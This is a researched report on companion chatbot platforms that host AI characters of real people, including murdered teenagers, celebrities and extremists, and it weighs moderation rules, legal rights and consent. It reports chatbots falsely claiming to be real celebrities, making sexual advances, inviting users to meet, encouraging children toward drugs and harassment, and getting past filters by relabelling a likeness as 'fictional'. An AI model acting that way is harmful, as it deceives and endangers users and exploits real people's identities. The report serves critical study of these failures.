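# AI characters of real people and mass killers: rules and safeguards for companion chatbot platforms

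## How companion platforms publish characters of real people

A companion platform is a service where people have ongoing, personal conversations with AI characters. Users write most of the characters and publish them for strangers to talk to, so a single platform can hold hundreds of thousands. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) report in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that the two largest platforms, Character.AI and JanitorAI, each get more than 100 million visits a month. Their characters include original inventions, figures from films and anime, and real people.

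Characters of real people raise two problems, impersonation and glorification, which often occur together, but fixing one does not always fix the other. Impersonation means presenting a character as a real, identifiable person without that person's consent, whether or not anyone is fooled. Glorification means presenting someone who committed serious violence, or the attack itself, as admirable, romantic or worth copying.

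### What goes into a character

Making a character takes a few minutes and no programming. On JanitorAI, the creator fills in a form, which JanitorAI's *The Basics* explains. The form requires a picture, a name, a text headed "personality", an opening message and a content rating tag. The creator can also add a scenario, more tags for search, and a biography, which is shown to human readers but not sent to the model. The personality text is the character description, which contains the instructions for the model on whom to play and how. It covers traits, appearance and backstory, and often includes sample dialogue.

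One large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes the lines for every character. Each time a user sends a message, the platform's software joins the character description, the scenario and the conversation into one text, and the model writes the next line to fit it. The opening message has a large effect for its length, because most models continue in its style. Creators can describe a celebrity briefly because the model's training text already contains plenty about them, but they have to type in the details of a private person.

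### One character, from the form to the complaint

Suppose a man makes a character of Ellen Marsh, a hypothetical dentist who once turned him down. He uploads the portrait from her clinic's website and gives her real name and town. He writes that she is vain and regrets leaving him, and has the character open the chat with an apology.

At creation, the platform can check the character's name, picture and text. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* reported that Character.AI keeps blocklists and adds the characters it removes to them. A blocklist can stop a film star's name but will not stop Ellen Marsh's, because nobody compiles lists of ordinary dentists. JanitorAI automatically checks uploaded pictures and asks creators to report permitted ones that are wrongly flagged. A check for nudity or gore would pass a clinic portrait anyway. The description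 reveals more, since it names a workplace and a town, but software cannot easily tell whether it describes a real dentist or a made-up one.

The creator then decides who may see the character. Caveduck, a smaller platform, offers the usual choices of private, open to anyone with the link, or public. A public character gets a profile page with its picture, a short introduction, tags and a count of its chats. Wei and colleagues note that most platforms do not show the full character description there, so a friend of Ellen Marsh who found the page could not read what the man had told the model about her, though the platform could. Listing a character is a form of publication even if nobody chats with it. Internet Matters, a British child-safety charity, found characters of the sex offenders Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell on Character.AI. Users under 18 could not talk to them but could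 still read their opening messages, some of which set disturbing scenes.

Platforms can also block searches for certain words, but users have found a way around this. *Character Flaws*, an investigation of five platforms by Graphika, a firm that maps online communities, describes outside catalogues where people look up characters using the blocked terms.

When a platform recommends characters, the platform itself chooses what people see. Character.AI has a Community Feed that shows trending material, according to TechIssuesToday. By this stage the platform also knows how many people are using a character, so it could have a person review anything popular before promoting it further. A platform can also choose which characters earn money. Caveduck lets creators earn from public characters but pays nothing for those with copyrighted or "real-world references", which removes one reason to make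 them without banning them.

During a chat, the platform can check the user's messages and the model's replies. Character.AI's guidelines describe automated tools, human review and filters in the model, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Such filters can recognise a sexual or violent reply, but an apology in Ellen Marsh's name looks like any other fiction. Platforms often fail to stop even conspicuous material. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 risky questions to characters on each of 16 platforms and got unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent on average, against 17.7 per cent for a comparison group of general-purpose models. They suspect that companies weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it to stay in character and speak more freely. The test used isolated questions in fresh chats, so it does not measure what happens over months of conversation.

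The last step is the user report. According to JanitorAI's *How To Report Content*, each character's page has a report button, users can also complain by email, and the moderation team reviews every report. This step matters most for Ellen Marsh because it is probably how the platform first learns that she exists and objects. For that to happen, she or someone who knows her has to come across the page.

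### Who writes the characters and who supplies the model

On Character.AI, users write the characters and the company supplies the model. The company once built its own models, but in 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had shifted towards open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, which anyone may download and adapt, Futurism reported. In *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), the company described training open models further for its own purposes, including chat. The platform has been in bankruptcy since October 2026 and will continue under a new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

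Meta's AI Studio lets people make characters for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp using Meta's model. Public figures can also make AI versions of themselves, so the same service can host likenesses made with and without the person's consent. Cole (2026) reported in *No One Is Like This* that another Meta product, the Muse chatbot, sexted while role-playing as real people, and that it encouraged a tester's boundary-pushing fan scenario when she wanted to see whether it would stop her.

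On SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI, as on Character.AI, users write the characters and the site provides a model to play them, but both sites cater to adults who want sexual role-play. JanitorAI uses its own model, JanitorLLM, by default, but users can connect an outside one instead. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One* explains how, and mentions that some outside models are "less filtered". The company now also sells access to outside models through JanitorAI's *janitor+ Router*. On Chub AI, as Graphika describes, users post "character cards", files that hold a character's personality and background, and other users can connect an outside model to play the character or download the card and run it on their own computers.

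These arrangements determine how much a platform can do about a character of a real person. If the user supplies the model, the site can still delete the listing, but another company controls the safeguards inside the model. If the user has downloaded the card, they still have their copy after the site deletes the listing.

### Five kinds of subject

**Living private people**, such as Ellen Marsh, risk harassment and harm to their privacy and reputation when platforms publish characters of them, and these characters rarely serve any public interest. JanitorAI's *Harassment* rule, last edited in November 2026, bans such characters. The ban also covers influencers, streamers and sex workers, whom the rule does not count as celebrities, and the avatars they perform under.

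**Celebrities** have a commercial interest in their name and face, and a personal interest in not appearing in sexual or degrading scenes. These interests compete with the public's interest in commenting on famous people and making fun of them. JanitorAI allows characters of widely recognised celebrities, with exceptions. For example, it never allows characters of real people under 18, even if the creator claims to have "aged up" the child.

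Relatives and estates can consent or complain on behalf of **the dead**, but their legal standing varies by US state. The longer ago someone died, the weaker their claims become and the stronger the case for letting students or enthusiasts talk to a character based on that person.

Characters of **victims of violence** can renew their families' grief or turn the loss into a joke. Graphika found at least three characters of George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. The two that Graphika reproduced used dehumanising language about him. JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies* rule forbids characters of real crime victims and their families, including parodies.

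**Perpetrators** are unusual because the main interests at stake are those of other people: survivors, bereaved families, and users who might come to admire the attack. Someone who has only been accused also has an interest in not being portrayed as a proven killer. In January 2025, Graphika searched Character.AI, JanitorAI, Chub AI, SpicyChat and CrushOn.AI and found characters of real violent extremists on all five. There were few of them, as no platform had more than 50 hateful and violent extremist characters in total.

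One person can belong to several of these groups. For example, a murdered teenager who was never famous counts as a dead person, a victim and a private person, so a rule written for celebrities' estates would suit her case poorly.

### Impersonation, parody, portrayal and glorification

The Ellen Marsh character is an impersonation. A prime minister renamed "Definitely Not the PM" who talks only about biscuits would be an open parody. A Napoleon character who explains why he retreated from Moscow is a historical portrayal. A character that presents a school gunman as a misunderstood boyfriend and calls his attack brave is glorification.

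Platforms have different rules for these characters. Cantina, another service for user-made bots, bans impersonation without express consent in its *Community Guidelines and Policies* but permits parody that makes plain it is not the real person. JanitorAI allows Napoleon and other figures from wars before 1914. It bans living politicians, real dictators of any period and everything it classes as true crime, even when the treatment is critical. Moderators can apply such a rule without judging tone, but it also excludes a sober character of a killer written for a criminology class. Character.AI permits fictional storytelling about violence but prohibits promoting real violence. ConductAtlas notes that the company does not define where one becomes the other. Each moderator therefore has to decide whether a story promotes real violence.

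Impersonation and glorification can also occur separately. If an imprisoned gunman consented, the boyfriend character would no longer impersonate him but would glorify him just as much. Without his consent, the criminology character would impersonate him without glorifying him.

### Labels, consent and the legal terms

Telling users that a character is AI does not solve the problem of consent. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise take it for a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Such a notice on the Ellen Marsh page could keep users from being deceived, but the page would still use her name, face and workplace in a story she never agreed to. Under JanitorAI's rules, a disclaimer, a fictional frame or a slightly altered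 name does not make a character acceptable if the private person remains identifiable. Character.AI forbids using someone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts", according to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, but the company does not define those contexts.

US law governs the use of a person's identity mainly through the **right of publicity**, which is set mostly by state law and lets people control certain uses of their name, image or voice. California's version is in section 3344 of its Civil Code. The right applies more easily to a singer whose face helps sell subscriptions than to a dentist whose face has no commercial value.

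**Section 230**, a federal law, generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post. A creator's picture and description of a character look like ordinary user posts, but the platform's own model may write the character's replies, and it is disputed whether Section 230 covers those replies.

**Notice and takedown** is a system in which a platform removes material after someone reports it. JanitorAI's *Copyrighted Content* describes one for copyright, in which the owner or a representative sends a valid request and the company removes the work without warning the creator.

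**Stay-down** is a duty or practice of stopping removed material from being posted again. Takedown alone often fails because anyone can create the same character again. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, noted that after Character.AI removed companions named in a press article, similar ones were still easy to find. After the company removed characters from well-known films and books, TechRadar found that users could still message "Harold Putter". Graphika found that creators of characters based on Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, misspelled his name and used his photograph to identify him. A stay-down rule that matches names would miss both, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to identify copies by face, description or some combination of them.

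## Chatbots of murdered and dead teenagers on Character.AI

Between October 2024 and March 2025, relatives, lawyers and journalists found public Character.AI characters of at least four dead teenagers. All four had become publicly known because of how they died. Character.AI's terms already banned the characters, and the company deleted them each time after someone outside the company pointed them out.

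### Jennifer Ann Crecente

Jennifer Crecente was 18 and in her last year of high school in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend lured her into the woods and shot her in February 2006. Her father, Drew, founded a charity against teen dating violence in her name and set up a Google alert for mentions of her. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), the alert led him on 2 October 2024 to a Character.AI profile with her full name and yearbook photograph.

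The profile falsely described her as a living technology journalist who loved video games. Her father suspected that an AI had written the biography and made an error, because her uncle, Brian Crecente, founded the gaming news site Kotaku. Futurism noted that nothing on the page indicated that the girl in the picture was a real person or that she had been murdered.

A counter on the profile showed 69 chats. Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* reported that Drew Crecente used a support form to ask the company to delete the character, keep its data on whoever had made it, and stop anyone from making another. An automated reply gave him a case number. His brother then posted angrily on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers. An hour and a half later, the company replied there that it had removed the character for breaking its impersonation policy. Drew himself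 had heard nothing more when he spoke to Loh. He said that people without a journalist in the family "have no recourse".

Character.AI's terms of service barred users from impersonating any person or entity, and a spokesperson said the company enforced this with blocklists and by reviewing reports. Yet the site openly hosted characters of Elon Musk and the rapper Nicki Minaj. When The Washington Post asked about them, the company said it investigates reports of impersonation, so in practice the rule mostly protected people who complained.

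### Molly Russell, Brianna Ghey and Sewell Setzer

Four weeks later the Telegraph found characters of two British teenagers. Molly Russell took her own life in 2017, aged 14, after viewing suicide material online. Brianna Ghey was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023. *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024) reports that the Russell character had her photograph and a slightly misspelled name, and introduced itself as an "expert on the final years of Molly's life". Another character was based on Brianna's mother, who is alive.

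Character.AI's terms still banned impersonating "any person or entity". The company told the BBC, in *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*, that it moderated characters "both proactively and in response to user reports" and had deleted these chatbots once it learned of them. The charity set up in Molly's memory called the episode an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, cited both teenagers in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), where it reminded companies of their legal duties.

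Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, in February 2024, after long and intimate chats with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In March 2025, while the case was ongoing, she came across a character of her son on the site. Her lawyers then found several more through a simple search of the app, as Nolan (2025) reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*.

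Harrison Dupré, in *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User*, counted at least four chatbots impersonating the boy, each made by a different user and all on accounts listed as belonging to minors. Some mocked him. One, which its creator called a "tribute", asked whether the user could "free him from C.AI". The site's software had added suggested questions, as it does for every character, such as which superpower he would choose. Garcia's lawyers said a call feature also used a clone of his voice. One of them, Meetali Jain, recalled in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) that she asked a character how he felt about his family missing him. It answered that he missed them too, but "I think I can help more people in this consciousness".

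The company told Nolan that it had removed the characters for violating its terms. It said that users create hundreds of thousands of new characters every day, and that it was constantly extending its blocklist to stop users from creating this type.

### Removal after a complaint

The best argument for waiting for complaints is that users create too many characters for any company to have a person read each one. Relatives can recognize a real person when software can't, as with Jennifer Crecente, whose profile resembled that of an invented journalist. A complaint also shows that someone objects to the character.

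But someone has to find the character first, and in these cases it was a father, a newspaper, and a mother with her lawyers. Drew Crecente had to watch the web for mentions of his daughter for years, look at the page, write to the company and then wait. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to forbid something and then allow it until someone hurt by it brought it up. The public cases can't show how many such characters the company's blocklists stop, or how many go unnoticed because the family has no alert set.

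Reporting a character does not always get it removed. In December 2024, Futurism flagged characters of children killed in school shootings, including Sandy Hook and Columbine, and Character.AI took down only some of them, Harrison Dupré wrote.

Removing a character after a report does not stop people from making another. Four people separately made characters of Setzer. By then the company had been defending a lawsuit over his death for five months, so it already knew his name. Either it had not put the name on its blocklist or variations of the name got past it.

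Other services offer families little more. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined the public pages of 93 products, most of them memorial services and 17 of them persona or companion platforms. Only 11 described a clear process for impersonation complaints or takedowns. Another 52 had a generic report form, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 had no visible way to complain. Some may handle complaints well in private, but a relative without an account can see only the public pages.

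### What relatives can claim in law

Relatives can cite a platform's terms of service but usually cannot enforce them, because the terms are a contract between the company and its users. To sue, a family needs a legal right of its own, and several of the obvious rights end when a person dies.

In the United States and Britain, a defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation suffers, and the law generally treats the dead as having no reputation left to injure. Parents therefore can't sue over a lie about their dead daughter, only over one about themselves. This rule lets historians and reporters write about the dead without being sued by their descendants. The rule probably made no difference to the Crecentes, since calling Jennifer a knowledgeable journalist was false but flattering, and even a living person would struggle to win damages for it.

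Privacy law has a similar gap. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) points out that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, excludes the dead. Britain's data protection law also covers only the living. In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025) finds that the dead have few privacy rights under American law.

Only some US states extend the right of publicity past death, and they differ on how long it lasts and whom it covers. Legislators have mostly had entertainers in mind. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (Arbel and Lopez, 2025) describes the Tennessee and California statutes as protection for celebrity likenesses. New York passed a law against replicas of dead celebrities in 2021. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023) see some concern for dignity and privacy in that law, as well as for money, in *Governing ghostbots*. The federal NO FAKES Act, which addresses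 digital replicas, has its own provisions for the dead.

Texas, where Jennifer lived and died, protects a person's name or likeness for 50 years after death, but only if it had commercial value at death or acquired some later. California has a similar test. Jennifer's name had no commercial value when she died in 2006. Her father could argue that it gained some when a company used it to attract visitors, but the chatbot's 69 chats would be weak evidence. Popular characters on the site had drawn more than 20 million, according to the Daily Dot.

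Haneman thinks existing law is probably enough to deal with unauthorised commercial resurrections, and proposes a right to have a dead person's data deleted so that nobody can build a replica from it. That right would help against a chatbot made from private messages, but would not have helped here, because the creator needed only a name and a photograph that matched those in press reports of the murder.

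Drew Crecente told the company that the character "intentionally inflicts emotional distress" on the family, in a letter his brother gave to the Daily Dot. A claim for emotional distress belongs to the father himself, so his daughter's death does not end it. Courts usually require conduct that is outrageous and either intentional or reckless. The most likely defendant is a user whose identity only the company might know. Suing the company instead would raise the disputed question of whether Section 230 protects it.

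### Four rules and the Crecente case

A family-consent rule would ban characters of dead private people unless relatives agree. The existing terms already forbade the Crecente character, so a second ban would add little by itself. It would help if the platform also asked anyone who enters a full name and a photograph whether the person is real and, if so, held the character back until relatives consented. That would stop honest or careless creators, but liars would get through unless the platform checked their answers. In the Crecente case, a search for the name or the picture would probably have turned up the murder.

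Such a rule has to define who counts as private. Jennifer's killing led Texas to pass a law on dating violence in schools, and Molly Russell's name is well known in Britain, so a test based on press coverage would exclude the people the rule is meant for. A better test is whether the person had a public role while alive. The rule also needs a limit on how long after a death it applies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI character of Anne Frank, who also died as a teenager, and teachers may have good reason to use it.

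Critics can fairly ask why a chatbot maker should need a family's permission to portray the dead when biographers and novelists do not. One answer is that an author chooses a book's words, while a model generates new lines in a dead girl's voice for every visitor and nobody reads them first. But novelists also invent speech for real people, and relatives can use a veto to hide an embarrassing truth. The objection is stronger against a law than against a platform's own rule, because people can still write about the case elsewhere if a company declines to host a character.

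**A reporting route for relatives** would have replaced the automated reply with a named process and a deadline. Shi and DiFranzo want platforms to publish who may object, what evidence they need, who decides, and whether the character stays up during the review. Crecente would still have had to find the page himself, and he would have gained little time because the character was removed the same day. A family without a relative with a large online following might gain a lot more. Someone could pose as a parent to silence a character they dislike, but pausing the character while staff check the claim would do little harm, because the platform can restore it if the claim fails.

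Crecente told the company to block future characters of his daughter, a safeguard known as **stay-down**. It could not have prevented the first character, but a block on her full name would have caught later ones that reused it, with few false positives because few people share the name. Blocking "Sewell" or "Molly" alone would produce many false positives, while an exact match on Molly Russell's full name would have missed the character that misspelled it. Also matching the yearbook photograph of Crecente's daughter would catch a copy under another name, but only if it used the same picture.

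**A register of protected names** could work before anyone makes a character. Families would enter a name and some photographs once, and every participating platform would check new characters against them. Crecente, who already kept an alert for his daughter's name, might well have signed up. But most parents have no reason to think of registering until someone makes a chatbot of their child, and families who enrolled would still have to do the work, only earlier. Platforms could fill part of the register themselves from news reports of murdered and missing children. They would have to keep it confidential, because a public list of dead children would be useful to anyone who wanted to mock them. A match should lead to a human check, since living people share names with the dead.

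### Memorial chatbots and consent

Some bereaved people want to talk to a chatbot of the person they lost. Researchers call these griefbots, deadbots or "generative ghosts", a term from Morris and Brubaker's *Generative Ghosts* (2024) for AI systems that represent a dead person and produce new material in their name. Shi and DiFranzo recount several cases. James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" from about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father, who took part willingly. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him for his family. Joshua Barbeau used a service called Project December to make a chatbot of his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from her old messages, and there is no record that she had agreed to this.

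The argument for chatbots of the dead is that people can mourn without breaking off their relationship with the person who died. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) suggests that such chatbots can support "continuing bonds" with the dead and help people find meaning in a loss. Li and Lan's *Remember You* (2026) cites research on the comfort of a private space where mourners can expect a reply. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had each spent at least a month with a chatbot of someone who had died. One said that talking to her AI grandmother had "deepened the precious memories between us".

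Another mourner showed the chatbot a photograph, and it told her about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the day or the model had made it up. *The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which recounts the interviews, also discusses a paper by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward. She calls this "mnemonic distortion", in which invented details arrive in the same familiar voice as true ones and become part of what the mourner remembers. Ward thinks the risk depends on design and does not call for a ban. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on another small study, which suggests that emotional fit matters more than accuracy in making a chatbot feel real. If so, mourners may take comfort from a chatbot without noticing its errors.

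Li and Lan's study is weak evidence of benefit because they recruited from online communities that discuss digital mourning, and people who found the experience upsetting had probably stopped before the month was up. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use such a chatbot after losing a partner, but that is no reason to forbid it to those who would.

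A platform could exempt private characters from the ban. Mourners would lose little by keeping a character private, since they rarely need strangers to join the conversation, and no father would come across his daughter's face through a Google alert. But private characters could still be made without consent. If the Crecente character had been private, a stranger could have kept talking to it without the family knowing.

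The alternative is an exemption based on consent. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* summarises a proposal by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska to require consent from the person while alive, or at least from the next of kin, and also from whoever will use the chatbot. The user's consent matters because relatives differ. Bommer's wife, for example, was unsure whether she would ever use his chatbot. Harbinja and colleagues would let people refuse in advance through an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in a will. But an estate planner who reviews wills daily told Ars Technica, for *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost*, that she had yet to see one that dealt with AI. Few teenagers write wills, so the decision would nearly always fall to their parents. If the parents of a murdered child disagree, one parent's objection should probably be enough to block the chatbot.

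Someone who consents to a family memorial has not necessarily consented to a public character that strangers can steer into sexual or degrading scenes, so the safest exception would require both consent and restricted access. It would allow the Vlahos and Bommer chatbots and exclude the "tribute" to Sewell Setzer. It would be hardest on someone like Barbeau, who would need permission from Pereira's family, though he could avoid asking by running a model on his own computer.

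## Celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms

Meta's apps carried flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, made without her permission, until reporters began testing them. This happened even though Swift, unlike Drew Crecente, has lawyers and agents to watch how other people use her name.

Reuters spent several weeks testing celebrity chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It published its findings at the end of August 2025, and Dawn ran the story as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025). Reuters found dozens of these chatbots, including characters of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool. The characters often claimed to be the real celebrities, routinely made sexual advances, and often invited the test user to meet. When testers asked characters of adult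 celebrities for intimate pictures, the chatbots produced photorealistic images of the stars in bathtubs, or in lingerie with their legs spread.

One public character portrayed Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old film actor. When asked for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image with the comment "Pretty cute, huh?"

The Reuters story shows what these characters would do for a user who played along, but it does not report how often they did the same for ordinary users.

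### The characters a Meta employee made

Reuters traced at least three of the characters to a product leader in Meta's generative AI division, including two Taylor Swift "parodies" and a character based on the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. When the tester said he was single, one of the Swift characters asked, "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?" and suggested that they write a love story together. The Swift characters also invited him to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus.

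The same employee had made a dominatrix chatbot and a "Roman Empire Simulator" that offered the user the role of an 18-year-old peasant girl sold into sex slavery. Yet Meta had told Business Insider, which was testing a vampire boyfriend chatbot on the service, that it did not permit AIs with "overly sexual attributes".

Counters on the employee's chatbots showed that users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. That total covers all her characters, and Reuters had no separate figure for Swift or Hamilton. The audience was still far larger than the Jennifer Crecente character's. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the employee had made the characters as part of product testing. Meta took them down shortly after Reuters started trying them.

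Companies that host other people's material usually argue that whoever posted it is responsible for it. That argument has some force when a stranger uploads a Scarlett Johansson character among thousands of others, but very little when the creator is a manager in the division that runs the product. One employee's choice of chatbots is not company policy, and nothing in the Reuters story suggests that senior executives approved them. But employers are generally responsible for what staff do as part of their jobs, and Stone's description of the characters as product testing made it harder to argue that the manager had acted on her own.

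Meta also contributes a good deal to the characters its users make, since its software generates their replies and images. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a guide for character creators, lists image generation among the features on by default. In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford, distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself. She was discussing Meta's internal chatbot standards in general. In the fuller text carried by BOOM, she said that the law had no answers yet, but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". The dispute over Section 230 is part of that legal uncertainty.

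### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's written rules were strict at first. According to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*, AI Studio's usage policy let users create AI versions only of themselves. By early 2025, Futurism reported, the policy barred characters that impersonated living people and allowed real people only if they had been dead for more than 100 years. Users had to submit a character for review before sharing it with close friends or the public. These written rules were much stricter than JanitorAI's rule, which permits widely recognised celebrities.

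NBC News nevertheless found characters of Swift and Justin Bieber. One was named "Taylor Swif" and had a picture of a brunette woman playing a guitar, according to Arpu's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler*. A human reviewer should have caught that, even if a name filter did not. Meta removed the characters that NBC pointed out but left up others of the same people.

In March 2025 Ella Irwin, Meta's head of generative AI safety, said that safety guardrails had become too strict and that the company wanted to move towards "enabling freedom of expression", the technology news site 404 Media reported. By August, Stone was describing a looser rule on celebrities. He told Reuters that Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters that the company had labelled as parodies. Reuters found several without that label. The 100-year rule would have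 barred any Swift character, even a parody, so Meta had either relaxed the rule or begun to treat parody as an exception.

Stone admitted that Meta's tools should not have produced intimate pictures of adult stars or any pictures of child stars. He blamed the lingerie pictures on Meta's failure to enforce its policies. He did not call the labelled characters themselves a mistake. Yet Meta deleted about a dozen characters shortly before the story came out, including some labelled ones, which it had no obvious reason to delete if the label made them acceptable. Stone would not discuss the deletions.

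Several of the changes Meta has announced since then deal with age. In August 2025, it limited teenagers to a select group of characters, PC Gamer reported. In January 2026, it paused their access worldwide while it built a version for them (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The Decoder reported in *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* that the pause also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age-recognition software flags as minors.

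In July 2026, Meta launched an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Meta did not notify the person, who had to opt out to prevent this, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and Meta dropped the feature three days after launch, according to the law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). Meta told Axios that the generator had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Meta's latest statement on celebrity characters appears to be Stone's, which was that the company prohibits direct impersonation but allows labelled parody.

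### What a parody label can fix

A character labeled "parody" may still tell the user that it really is Taylor Swift. Reuters did not count how many characters did both, but many had the label and the claim was common. The user reads the label once, before the chat begins. The character may contradict it an hour later, when the user has grown attached, asks directly and most needs the truth. Both statements come from Meta, which applied the label and whose model wrote the reply.

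A notice that stays on screen and a model that drops the role when someone asks whether it is real would together prevent most of this deception, but they might not protect everyone. Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York. The chatbot was a variant of a persona Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Someone in his position might ignore any notice, so it would be safer to stop characters from proposing meetings at all.

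A "parody" label does not prevent the sexual use of a celebrity's likeness. A person who sees a labelled sexual image of Anne Hathaway knows that it is fake, but the image still sexualises her. Meta's internal standards restricted the images themselves. Global News reported that they required staff to reject a request for Taylor Swift "completely naked" outright, and suggested answering a request for a topless picture with one of Swift holding an enormous fish.

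A label also gives the star no control over what the character says or whom it encourages. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told Reuters that users might form romantic attachments to a chatbot that claims to be a celebrity, and that stalkers were already a serious danger to performers. The adult performer Vanniall told Cole that some of her fans had admitted to "practising" on chatbots before talking to her. When Vanniall tested Meta's Muse by posing as a fan, it first refused to play her as someone who never says no, explaining that her work in adult films was not consent to the role-play. It then offered an identical "fictional" version of her. Vanniall was still fully recognisable under that label, as Swift had been on the profiles labelled "parody".

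The third harm is lost income. A star who might license an official chatbot has to compete with free, unlicensed ones, and Meta knew such licences had value because it had recruited celebrities for its own characters in 2023. Vanniall complained that Meta earned money from a sexual chatbot while restricting human performers who did much less. The evidence of actual losses is thin, as none of the people Reuters quoted gave a figure, but the right of publicity exists largely to protect this kind of income. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's version has an exception for entirely new work. He doubted that the Meta characters qualified, because they simply used the stars' images.

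### Tests with children's accounts on Character.AI

Two US child-safety groups tested what such characters would say to children. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), produced with Heat Initiative, describes 50 hours of conversation on Character.AI. Adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and picked ten characters to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions. The researchers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five minutes, and then held longer conversations with the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions of their own.

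They logged 669 harmful replies, about one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or other dangerous behaviour, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

Twelve of the 50 characters portrayed real people, and nine of those were for "Connor", a 15-year-old sports fan. A character based on the American football star Patrick Mahomes offered Connor marijuana gummies just after Connor had repeated his age. When Connor said that his father wanted an Uzi to shoot up the factory that had fired him, the Mahomes character called the feeling understandable. A character based on the internet personality Sam Hyde helped Connor plan how to humiliate a transgender classmate. The groups also quote a character based on the singer Chappell Roan, not among the 50, that explained to a 14-year-old why a romance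 between them was fine. Some of the celebrity characters had voices that closely copied the stars' own.

The total of 669 needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted excessive praise and cuddling as grooming, and a failure to challenge a stereotype as hate speech. They also raised some of the sensitive topics themselves and spent most of their time with the most responsive characters. They gave no separate total for celebrities, so the test cannot show that a Mahomes character is riskier than an invented one. The most detailed grooming transcripts involve invented characters, such as a 34-year-old art teacher who confesses his feelings to a 12-year-old girl. The transcripts do show that characters often behaved no differently after being told a child's age, on an account registered to a child. They also show how a celebrity can be harmed without knowing it, since a boy who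 admires Mahomes heard all this from a character using Mahomes's name.

In October 2025, the month after the groups published, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat with characters. Megan Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, called this a "good first step" but asked how the company would verify ages (Fortune, 2025).

### The case for celebrity characters

Banning every character of a living celebrity who has not agreed to it would remove a lot of harmless speech and some valuable speech, though the rule would be simple. Fans have written stories about real musicians and actors for decades, mostly for each other and for no money, and readers know that the stories are invented. A chatbot that lets a fan argue with a favourite singer about an album's track order is a small extension of that hobby.

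Satire has a stronger claim to be allowed without the subject's permission, because its targets rarely give it. Requiring permission for characters of presidents or billionaires would remove the mocking ones and leave the flattering ones. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to let the television preacher Jerry Falwell collect damages for a mock advertisement that portrayed him describing drunken sex with his mother. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take it for fact. Unlike a cartoon, a satirical chatbot can answer a user's objections, which makes it a good way to expose a politician's evasions.

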